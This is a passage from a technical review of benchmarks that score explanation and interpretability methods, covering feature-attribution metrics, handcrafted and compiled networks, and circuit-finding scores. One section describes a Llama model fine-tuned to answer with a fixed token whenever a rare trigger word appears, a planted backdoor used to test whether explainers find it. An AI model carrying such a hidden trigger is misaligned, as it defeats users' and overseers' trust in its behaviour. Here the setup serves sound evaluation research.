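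A single software setting can have the same effect on one explainer. OpenXAI uses Captum's implementation of *Integrated Gradients* but turns off its default multiplication by the inputs. With the multiplication on and a baseline of all zeros, Integrated Gradients would give each feature w_i x_i times a common factor. It would then rank features the same way as gradient times input, so its feature agreement on HELOC would fall from 1.000 to 0.205.

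The size of the penalty also depends on the data. On OpenXAI's synthetic dataset, gradient times input has a rank correlation of 0.895 with the coefficients, compared with 0.291 on HELOC. This is probably because most of the synthetic features have similar values after rescaling, and multiplying every coefficient by roughly the same number does not change their order.

The published feature agreement scores probably cover only the top few features, although Agarwal and colleagues describe an average over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking of HELOC's 23 features should share K/23 of its top K with the answer key, which averages 0.52 over all cut-offs and 0.152 over cut-offs 1 to 6. The random baseline scored 0.149. Six is a quarter of 23, rounded up, and the random scores for Adult Income and Framingham also fit an average over cut-offs up to a quarter of the features.

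Coefficients are still a fair test of methods that try to estimate slopes. OpenXAI's version of LIME samples variations close to the applicant, so its linear fit should approximate the gradient. On HELOC it put only 68% of the leading features in the right position, a real error that probably comes from sampling. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such results can help identify the limitations of existing methods, which is true of LIME but not of SHAP.

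### Handcrafted networks in XAI-Units

In software engineering, a unit test checks one small piece of a program. Lee and colleagues apply the idea to explainers. For each tabular test they generate data and build a small neural network whose weights they set by formula, so that it computes a known function without error. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour:

- Weighted features: the output is a weighted sum.
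- Conflicting features: a second feature can cancel the effect of the first. A normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, for example, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
- Interacting features: the weight on one feature depends on another, as when salary counts differently towards a credit score for young and old clients.
- Pertinent negatives: a value of zero carries information, like a heart rate of zero.
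- Uncertainty: some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they have no effect on the predicted probabilities.
- Shattered gradients: a tiny change in the input alters the gradient sharply but hardly changes the output.
- Boolean formulas: the network computes a logical expression built from AND, OR and NOT.

For most of these tests, the correct importance of a feature is the change in output when the feature is set to zero. In the weighted-sum network that change is w_i x_i, so the correct answer for the input (0.1, 2) is (0.3, 2), which ranks the features in the opposite order to OpenXAI's answer. Vanilla gradient would fail this test, but it is not among the seven explainers in the published results. LIME passes with an error of 0.000, so the version Lee and colleagues ran must report contributions to the output. OpenXAI's LIME reports slopes, so two leaderboards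 can both list "LIME" while scoring different explanations.

The table gives the mean squared error on some of the harder tests (lower is better). The trained networks learned the same task from data. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the features. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.

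| Explainer | Conflicting, handcrafted | Conflicting, trained | Interacting, handcrafted | Pertinent negatives, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
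| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

In the handcrafted network, Shapley value sampling does best on conflicting features but worse than the gradient methods on interacting ones. Much of this difference comes from the formulas Lee and colleagues use to define the correct credit for each feature. When two features act together, the credit for each depends on which is added first, and the formulas use opposite orders in the two tests. For example, if feature x adds 4 to the output on its own and feature c cancels it, x gets a credit of 4 when added first and 0 when added after c. In another network, where x adds 2 on its own and 6 when c is present, and c alone adds nothing, x gets 2 when added first and 6 when added after c.

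| Network | Order in the answer key | Correct answer | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | x, then c | x = 4, c = −4 | x = 2, c = −2 |
| Interacting | c, then x | x = 6, c = 0 | x = 4, c = 2 |

Shapley values average over both orders, so even a perfect estimate of them would match neither key. In the credit example, the key assigns no importance to the client's age, even though age determines how much salary counts. This convention is defensible, but it favors methods that follow it, much as OpenXAI favors vanilla gradient.

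The test for pertinent negatives has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues say that a good explainer should ideally assign some importance to a heart rate of zero. But the formula in their appendix gives a feature that is already zero an importance of zero, because setting it to zero changes nothing. An explainer that ignored the heart rate would therefore match the answer key.

The answer key can't explain KernelSHAP's errors, or the gap between 0.470 and 0.055, because KernelSHAP estimates the same values as Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP fits a linear model, which suits a non-linear network badly. But with enough samples, its estimates converge on the Shapley values even for non-linear models, so the likelier cause is that too few samples were used.

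XAI-Units revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. In the uncertainty test, an explainer should give zero attribution to features that don't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while every other method scored 0.000. The researchers found that Captum applied a normalisation step when explaining the final probabilities, but the original DeepLIFT paper recommends that step for the raw class scores, which the network computes first. When they explained the raw scores and added the normalisation, the error fell to zero. They could look for a bug because they knew the right answer exactly, whereas on an ordinary trained network they might well have taken the bad score for a weakness of DeepLIFT itself.

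The ranking of explainers on a handcrafted network can also be a poor guide to their ranking on trained ones. On conflicting features, Integrated Gradients has an error of 0.175 on the handcrafted network and 0.060 on trained networks, where it narrowly beats Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues explain that a conflict pushes the handcrafted network's internal gradients to zero, so gradient methods assign no importance to either feature. They suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many units, so some gradient remains. The answer key is less reliable for the trained networks, however, because they fit the task imperfectly.

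The benchmark's text test shows the same tension in a language model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters to reply with one fixed token whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt. A good explainer should assign its importance to that word. They made two versions, training one more aggressively to respond to the trigger. The scores below are roughly the share of importance assigned to the trigger word.

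| Explainer | Ordinary version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (remove each token in turn) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The order is the same in both columns, which is encouraging. But the clear result came from the aggressive version, which had lost most of its other abilities. It got only 8% of a set of school maths problems right, compared with about 50% for the original model. The ordinary version kept its maths ability and always responded to the trigger, yet no explainer put even a tenth of its importance on the trigger.

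### Networks built around a known circuit

To score a method that looks for circuits, the organiser has to know which components inside the network produce the response, not just which word triggers it. Lindner and others released a tool for this, Tracr, in 2023. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr compiles it into a transformer's weights, so the researcher can tell from the program which components matter.

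*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) objects that these compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero. They also lack superposition, the storage of several concepts in the same units, which researchers believe is common in trained networks. A circuit-finding method tuned on compiled networks might therefore not work on other networks.

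InterpBench therefore uses the compiled network as a blueprint and trains a new transformer to follow it. One of the programs, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An early component marks each token as "x" or not, and a later one averages the marks. For "x a a a" the final answer is 0.25, and for "x x x a" it is 0.75. The training method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, makes three demands on the new network:

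1. It must give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. Its components must play their assigned roles. If the marks from "x x x a" replace the marks while the network is processing "x a a a", the answer should become 0.75, as it does in the compiled network.
3. Components outside the circuit must not matter. If their activations from "x x x a" replace the originals, the answer should stay at 0.25.

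Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained with an earlier version of the method, which lacked the third demand, passed the swapping test but still used components outside the intended circuit. With the third demand, they trained their main sixteen networks until each passed both swapping tests on every validation example. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 from compiled programs and one for a language task called indirect object identification (IOI). In that task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

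The trained networks are more realistic than the compiled ones in the two ways that Gupta and colleagues checked. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed similarly to those of an ordinarily trained network. They also ran ACDC, an automatic circuit-finding method, on all three kinds of network and removed the components it rejected. After this removal, the trained networks' accuracies correlated better with those of ordinary networks than the compiled networks' accuracies did.

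Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits in the answer key may not be "entirely true", because some components outside them affected the output when set to zero instead of being given activations from another input. They add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The third demand also lets an outside component contribute a constant amount, since replacing a constant with the same constant doesn't change the output.

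### Exact patching below chance

InterpBench and MIB score circuit methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

On InterpBench's sixteen main networks, ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC swaps activations along an edge and measures the effect directly, whereas EAP-IG estimates the effect from gradients at several points. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect from a single gradient and needs less computation, did poorly.

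Mueller and colleagues trained one network of this kind for MIB, on the IOI task, and report these scores among others:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, replacing activations with their average | 0.78 |
| EAP, replacing activations with counterfactual ones | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random baseline | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

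EAP-IG-activations takes its steps between two sets of internal activations, and EAP-IG-inputs takes them between two inputs. Gupta and colleagues cite the same paper for EAP-IG that MIB credits with the activations version, so this version does well on both benchmarks. Their results differ for plain EAP, which did badly on InterpBench but beats EAP-IG-inputs here.

The most surprising result came from exact edge patching, which ranked edges outside the circuit above edges inside it about 72% of the time. It directly measures the effect of swapping each edge, which the EAP methods only approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may miss how edges work together. ACDC also swaps activations, but it removes edges as it goes, so it tests each one with the earlier removals in place. This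 may help explain why it did well on InterpBench.

Neither suggestion fully explains a score so far below chance. Too few examples would normally add noise and pull the score towards 0.5. Another possibility is that the scoring ranked edges from most positive to most negative, which would put circuit edges with strong negative effects last. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, about the same as EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues do not say whether they used signed scores for this column.

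The methods rank differently on real language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. MIB scores a circuit there by how well it preserves the model's behaviour, and EAP-IG-inputs is the best method overall. Exact edge patching, the worst method on the built network, has the best scores for the same IOI task on GPT-2 Small.

Some of this mismatch could arise even if both scores worked properly. Suppose a network has ten edges and four of them form the circuit. Two of the four have effects of 10 and 8 on the output, and the other two have effects of 0.2 and 0.1. Method A ranks the two edges with large effects first and the two with small effects last. Method B ranks the two with small effects first and the two with large effects third and fourth.

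| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of the total effect captured by the top two edges | 98% | 2% |

AUROC counts every circuit edge equally, so method A does no better than guessing. A score based on behaviour would strongly favour method A for small circuits. Which method is better depends on whether the user wants a complete list of the parts or a short list that reproduces most of the behaviour.

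The cause could also be the built network itself, or chance. Random scores should average 0.5, and the 0.44 in the table gives some idea of how far a result can drift on one small network. The difference between 0.71 and 0.73 is therefore probably meaningless, and even the gap between the two versions of EAP-IG is uncertain. Mueller and colleagues report only AUROC for the built network and only behavioural scores for the real models. Computing the behavioural scores on the built network too would help show whether the metric or the model is responsible.

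### From small built models to large trained ones

MIB's built network does one task and has six layers, with four attention heads each, and represents each token with 64 numbers. The largest language model in MIB has eight billion parameters and can do thousands of tasks. Gupta and colleagues warn that, because of such differences, results on InterpBench may not represent larger models. They did not test sparse autoencoders, a popular way of finding concepts inside language models, because their networks have too few concepts for the results to be meaningful.

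They nevertheless defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis". They argue that if a method can't find the right circuit in a small network with one task, it won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. This would make the benchmark useful for ruling methods out, even if passing it proved little.

The argument works only if built networks are easier than natural ones in every relevant way, and there is evidence that they aren't. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass the swapping tests perfectly. They think the small gradients could explain why plain EAP did badly. Lee and colleagues' handcrafted network for conflicting features also had vanishing gradients, and the gradient methods did better on trained networks. A leaderboard that eliminated methods by their score on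 MIB's built network would have excluded exact edge patching, which did best on GPT-2 Small.

When a method fails on a built model, it is better to investigate the cause, which is sometimes a bug, as with DeepLIFT, and sometimes an oddity of the construction that a natural model wouldn't share. Results should carry over to natural models better when they hold across many built models with different oddities, so in this respect InterpBench's sixteen networks are stronger evidence than MIB's one. Gupta and colleagues propose training networks that each contain many circuits. This would make them more like real language models, in which a method has to separate one task's components from those of all the others.

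## Scoring feature attributions on real data

Lenders train their credit models on past loans, so there is no known correct explanation to compare a given explanation with. Leaderboards that use models trained on real data like this rely mainly on perturbation metrics. These alter either the features an explanation ranks as important or the remaining features, and measure how much the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, altering the important features should change the output more.

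Adding noise, deleting a word and painting a pixel grey are all reasonable ways to alter a feature, but they can favour different explainers.

### Prediction gaps

OpenXAI adds noise. Let f(x) be the model's predicted probability for an input x, and let x′ be a copy of x with noise on the k top-ranked features. Then

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over many draws of the noise

PGU, the gap on unimportant features, has the same formula with the noise on the other features, and a lower score is better.

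Take the model f = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂, set k to 1 and make every perturbation exactly 0.5 in size.

| Explanation | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks x₁ first | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Ranks x₂ first | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

Both metrics depend only on the order of the features. If the correct attributions were 0.6 and 0.2, attributions of 6 and 2 would get the same score, even though they overstate each feature's effect tenfold.

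A metric called infidelity checks the attribution values themselves. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, it multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, adds the products to predict the change in output, and squares the error. Attributions of 0.6 and 0.2 predict every change in this model exactly. If both features fall by 0.5, attributions of 6 and 2 predict that the output will fall by 4.0, but it actually falls by 0.4, so the squared error is 12.96.

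On average across OpenXAI's datasets and models, vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME have the best PGI scores. The metric doesn't always favour the explanation closest to the model's coefficients, though. Agarwal and colleagues report these scores for the logistic regression on Adult Income:

| Explainer | Feature agreement | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.999 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
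| LIME | 0.924 | 0.126 | 0.063 |

LIME matches the coefficients less well but does slightly better on both prediction gaps. This may be because Adult Income mixes continuous and discrete features. Changing someone's category may be a bigger step than adding a little noise to their age, and ranking features by slope doesn't account for the size of the step.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Noise makes little sense for words, so ERASER deletes them. Let s be the probability the model gives to its original prediction, and let R be the rationale, the words that the explanation selects. ERASER's two metrics are

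- comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without R), where higher is better
- sufficiency = s(full text) − s(R alone), where lower is better

Comprehensiveness tests whether the model's prediction depends on the rationale, and sufficiency tests whether the rationale alone is enough to produce that prediction. For a feature attribution, the rationale is its k highest-ranked words. The word-deletion test on which LIME beat attention measured comprehensiveness.

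The two metrics can give conflicting results for an ordinary model. Suppose a classifier gives the film review "Superb, never boring" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It also gives 0.9 to "superb" alone, 0.8 to "never boring", 0.6 to "superb boring" and 0.5 to "never".

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 |
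| "never" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it makes the review positive on its own. "Never" scores higher on comprehensiveness because deleting it turns praise into criticism, whereas the review stays positive without "superb". Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of metric partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

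### Deletion and insertion curves

Images have too many pixels for a single cut-off to be informative, so researchers usually delete pixels step by step. The deletion metric replaces pixels with a fill-in value, starting with the most important, and records the model's score for the predicted class at each step. A smaller area under the curve of these scores is better, since the score should drop early if the explanation is faithful. The insertion metric starts with an image made up entirely of the fill-in value and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

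The fill-in value can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. An example is the earlier model f = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ with the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10.

| Alteration | Change from altering x₁ | Change from altering x₂ | Explainer with the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Vanilla gradient |
| Replace with zero | 0.60 | 2.00 | Gradient times input |

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For linear models, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score when the fill-in value is zero, while vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad get the best score when the software adds uniform noise. An organiser who picks a fill-in value therefore also chooses between explanations that divide up the output and explanations that measure slopes. OpenXAI made the same kind of choice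 when it used coefficients as its answer key.

They found the same sensitivity in a real network when they tested more than 15 explainers on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The fill-in values included noise, constants such as zero or the mean, averages of nearby pixels, and versions that kept part of the image's frequency spectrum. The deletion ranking changed greatly depending on which fill-in values they used.

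Insertion ranked explainers much more consistently across 11 fill-in values, but Picard and colleagues don't trust it either. About 80% of an explainer's insertion score came from steps at which the image was very unlike the training data. They think insertion mainly rewards explainers for quickly making the image more like the training data, whatever the fill-in value. If so, the consistent ranking is a poor reason to prefer insertion.

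### Retraining to remove the strangeness

Deletion in general faces the same objection. A photograph with grey holes in it looks unlike anything in the training set. If the model's accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the unfamiliar look of the holes.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

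Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better explainer.

An experiment on artificial data compared removing features with and without retraining the model. Only four of the 16 features were informative, and the experiment used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as features were removed, so the ranking wrongly looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features had been removed and the removal of informative ones began.

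On the photographs, vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion. SmoothGrad was worse than a single gradient estimate. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random deletion. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers on three image collections, generating 540 altered datasets and training five networks per dataset. If the 540 counts training and test sets separately, as 18 × 5 × 3 × 2 suggests, that means 1,350 networks. Later researchers ran smaller experiments. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs, and used CIFAR-10's small images because ImageNet would have taken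 too long.

ROAR also computes its score from newly trained networks rather than the model being explained, and these may rely on different features. Suppose a model relies on feature C, a near copy of A, and an explainer correctly ranks C first and A last. ROAR deletes C, the new network learns to use A, and accuracy barely falls, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every copy of a feature is gone, and they measure it at several levels of deletion in the hope of catching the sudden fall. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more an indicator of how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset. That can be useful to know, but a leaderboard with pre-trained models is meant to test explanations of those particular models.

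ROAR also seems to favour blurry explanations. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that its own method did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than two methods with smoother heat maps, and that smoothing its heat maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR and in a later metric, ROAD (Remove and Debias). This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. When ROAR removes scattered pixels, the retrained network can guess them from the pixels in between, but it can't recover a large solid patch that way.

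Small amounts of noise, as in PGI, keep the input close to the training data without retraining, but they also bias PGI towards explanations based on gradients. Picard and colleagues found that no existing fill-in value removed information without producing strange images. With most of these values, the model confidently predicted a class even for an image made only of filler. The researchers propose generating a separate filler image for each model by searching for one that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive.

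### Stability and division by small numbers

Stability metrics alter the input too, but they measure the change in the explanation. OpenXAI takes its three from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. If e is the explanation of x, and e′ is the explanation of a slightly altered input x′ with the same predicted class, relative input stability is

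RIS = the largest value, over many x′, of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ ÷ max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

The formula divides by e and x feature by feature, so it compares the percentage change in the explanation with the percentage change in the input. The double bars denote the overall size of a list of changes, and ε is a small constant that stops the denominator from reaching zero. Despite the name, a higher RIS means a less stable explanation.

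Percentages make it possible to compare explainers whose attributions have very different sizes, but a small change to an attribution near zero can be a very large percentage. Suppose x′ differs from x by 1% on each of two features, so the denominator is about 0.014. In both rows of this table, the second attribution rises by 0.01 and the first stays the same.

| Attributions for x | Attributions for x′ | Percentage change in the second | RIS |
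|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.01 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 2.0, 0.001 | 2.0, 0.011 | 1,000% | 707 |

The second explanation scores a thousand times worse, although a user would see no meaningful difference, since the second feature's attribution was tiny and still is. An explainer that correctly gives tiny attributions to irrelevant features can therefore look very unstable. If an attribution is exactly zero, the formula is undefined unless the software adds a workaround, because ε prevents division by zero only on the input side.

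Small perturbations cause a similar problem for explainers that use random samples. Suppose sampling alone changes every attribution by about 1% from run to run. The RIS is then about 1 if the input also changes by 1%, but about 1,000 if the input changes by only 0.001%. OpenXAI's results for logistic regression fit this pattern. The three explainers that don't use random samples do far better than LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which do use them and score in the same range as the random baseline.

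SmoothGrad's stability ranking in OpenXAI is odd because Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues had found it the most stable of the same explainers. They tested neural networks on three datasets, using 50 altered copies of each of 100 people's data, and relied on the two companion metrics described below. The choice of model, the metric, and settings such as the noise size and number of samples may each explain part of the reversal, so OpenXAI's ranking is weak evidence about SmoothGrad in general.

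The companion metrics replace the change in input in the denominator. Relative output stability (ROS) uses the change in the model's raw output scores, and relative representation stability (RRS) uses the percentage change in its internal activations. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues argue that an explanation ought to change when the model's behaviour does, even if the input has barely changed. ROS and RRS therefore penalise a large change in the explanation less when the scores or activations, respectively, also change a lot.

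A constant explanation gets the best possible score on all three metrics, because e − e′ is zero. The coefficients of a logistic regression, which would be a sensible explanation of that model, therefore get the same score as a list of ones.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, work with rankings instead of percentages. Because sampling makes each attribution vary, they treat it as a distribution and find how far down the list the order of the features remains reliable. This answers questions that LIME users have, such as whether the top three reasons would be the same if they ran it again.

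### Gaps between groups

An explainer can be accurate on average but worse for some people. OpenXAI measures this by averaging a faithfulness or stability score separately for two groups and comparing the averages. For example, an explainer with a PGU of 0.10 for men and 0.14 for women would have a gap of 0.04. Agarwal and colleagues treat a large gap as evidence of unfairness. Their published charts compare PGU for men and women, and the most notable disparities are for gradient times input and SHAP on Adult Income.

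Part of such a gap can come from the model. The factor p(1 − p) in a logistic regression's gradient is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1. If the model is unsure about most men and confident that most women have low incomes, the same noise will move the men's predictions almost three times as far. Men would then have a higher PGU even if the explanations were equally good. The random baseline is a rough check because its explanations are equally uninformative for everyone. If it shows a similar gap, the explainer is probably not the cause. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are good, since they can be equally bad for both groups.

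### Tests of the metrics themselves

Because so many metrics are available, researchers have begun to evaluate the metrics themselves. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced a framework for this, MetaQuantus, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They argue that without a correct explanation to compare against, researchers cannot establish whether a metric measures what it is meant to, but can still check whether it behaves consistently.

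MetaQuantus alters either the image or the model's weights. When the alteration is tiny and the predicted class stays the same, a good metric should rank the explainers in the same order as before. When the alteration is large enough to change the prediction, it should give the explanations worse scores. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two from each of five categories. The table gives some of their ImageNet results, averaged over the image and weight tests. Pixel-flipping is a form of deletion. Faithfulness correlation alters random groups of features and correlates the change in output with the groups' total attributions. Max-sensitivity is a stability metric, and complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads importance across features.

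| Metric | Share of ranks unchanged after a tiny alteration | Share of scores that worsened after a large one |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Complexity | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The ImageNet test used only three explainers. If a metric ranked them at random, a third of the ranks would stay the same by chance, and half of the scores would worsen. Faithfulness correlation's results almost exactly matched these rates, so its ranking on a single image seems to have been close to noise. The random groups are a likely cause. Averaging over a thousand images would remove much of this noise, so the metric could still be usable on a leaderboard even though it reveals little about any one explanation.

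Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. The Complexity metric, for example, never changed its ranking after a tiny alteration, but it rarely gave worse scores after a large one.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead creates a correct ranking to test metrics against. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to one explainer's explanations, so the least noisy version should rank first. The paper reports that its own metric recovers this order better than existing metrics on images, text and time series. Recovering this order is a useful minimum standard, but users normally have to choose between different methods, such as LIME and SHAP, and a metric that can detect added noise may still favour one of them for the wrong reason.

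### How often metrics disagree

The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It uses 20 metrics to score 17 explainers on images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space). Each type of data has three datasets and three model architectures. The resulting 326,790 heat maps and 378,000 scores are all public.

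For each explainer, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks under different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. For gradient times input, DeepLIFT, ScoreCAM and Occlusion, the metrics agreed better than chance in only about 27% of cases. Some of the tests involved as few as three metrics and could easily miss real agreement, so the other 73% weren't necessarily disagreements.

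The full rankings can differ widely from one metric to another. These are ranks out of 17 on images, under five faithfulness metrics that all add or remove parts of the image. LRP attention traces a prediction back through a transformer's attention layers, and Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time.

| Metric | LRP attention | Occlusion | Expected Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
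| Pixel-flipping | 1 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| Insertion | 4 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| Deletion | 6 | 15 | 4 | 17 |
| Iterative Removal of Features | 16 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| ROAD | 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

A leaderboard based on pixel-flipping would rank LRP attention first and Occlusion second from last. One based on Iterative Removal of Features would rank LRP attention second from last and Occlusion fifth. LIME does poorly on all five metrics, so users can be fairly confident in avoiding it for images, at least with the settings Klein and colleagues chose.

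They recommend using many metrics and reporting each explainer's average rank together with its spread. The spread is essential because an explainer's rank can vary widely between metrics. LRP attention, for example, has a mediocre-looking average rank of 7.5 across all eleven faithfulness metrics, but it ranks first on three of them and 16th or 17th on three others. Averaging also gives extra weight to any idea that several metrics share, so a leaderboard with five versions of deletion and one of infidelity would mostly measure deletion.

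Agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee that they're right, either. LATEC's three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, and all tended to give higher complexity scores to the broad, smooth heat maps of Grad-CAM and similar methods than to speckled ones. Klein and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and point out that all three metrics treat each pixel separately, so they don't account for whether the important pixels are next to each other.

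Researchers also disagree about how much the ranking depends on the data and model. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and architectures within one type of data, except for Grad-CAM-style methods and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation). *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports that rankings differed widely across datasets, architectures and evaluation procedures, and were consistent only between checkpoints of the same training run. It also reports that ROAD, which was meant to make rankings more consistent, does no better than simple baselines when tested on a wider range of models and data. LATEC's medians and averages probably smooth out some of the variation, so its ranking may not be a reliable guide to choosing an explainer for one particular model.

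More recent work suggests that the metrics fall into clusters. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents as both text and images, correlated the rankings from seven faithfulness metrics. Five agreed strongly, including faithfulness correlation and a version of sufficiency. Infidelity and monotonicity were correlated with none of the others. Infidelity may differ because it checks the size of the attributions. An explainer that puts the features in the right order but on the wrong scale will do well on a deletion metric and badly on infidelity.

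Infidelity isn't always the outlier among the metrics, however. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric based on how well a predictor built from the explanations reproduces the original model's output. For explainers compared on the same dataset, model and data split, the new metric's ranking had a correlation of 0.452 with faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with infidelity. These correlations are low enough that the new metric could rank a different explainer first than either of the other two.

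*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) asks anyone who publishes a metric to list related metrics and, where they diverge, to state which property should take priority in the intended use and why. Shanklin and colleagues work through such a case. American lenders who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and a bank has proposed selecting those reasons by their average Shapley-style contribution. The disclosure rules support some of the choices in that procedure but leave others open. They do narrow the choice of metric, since a metric that checks the exact size of each attribution would test information that is not shown to the applicant, who receives only a short list of reasons without numbers.

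## Scoring circuits and internal features of language models

The perturbation metrics described so far alter a model's input. Researchers who study a network's internals alter its activations instead and check whether the prediction changes as their explanation implies. MIB scores both circuits and featurizers this way.

### Tasks, models and counterfactual inputs

Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that researchers had already studied closely and two that they had hardly touched, because methods developed on the same few tasks may not work elsewhere:

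- Indirect object identification (IOI), the sentence-completion task with Mary and John.
- Arithmetic: adding or subtracting two numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about colours, in which the question itself states the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?").
- ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, split into an easy and a challenge set.

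The language models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB doesn't test a model on tasks the model can't do, since there would be no mechanism to find. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the IOI sentences right but only 6% of the colour questions.

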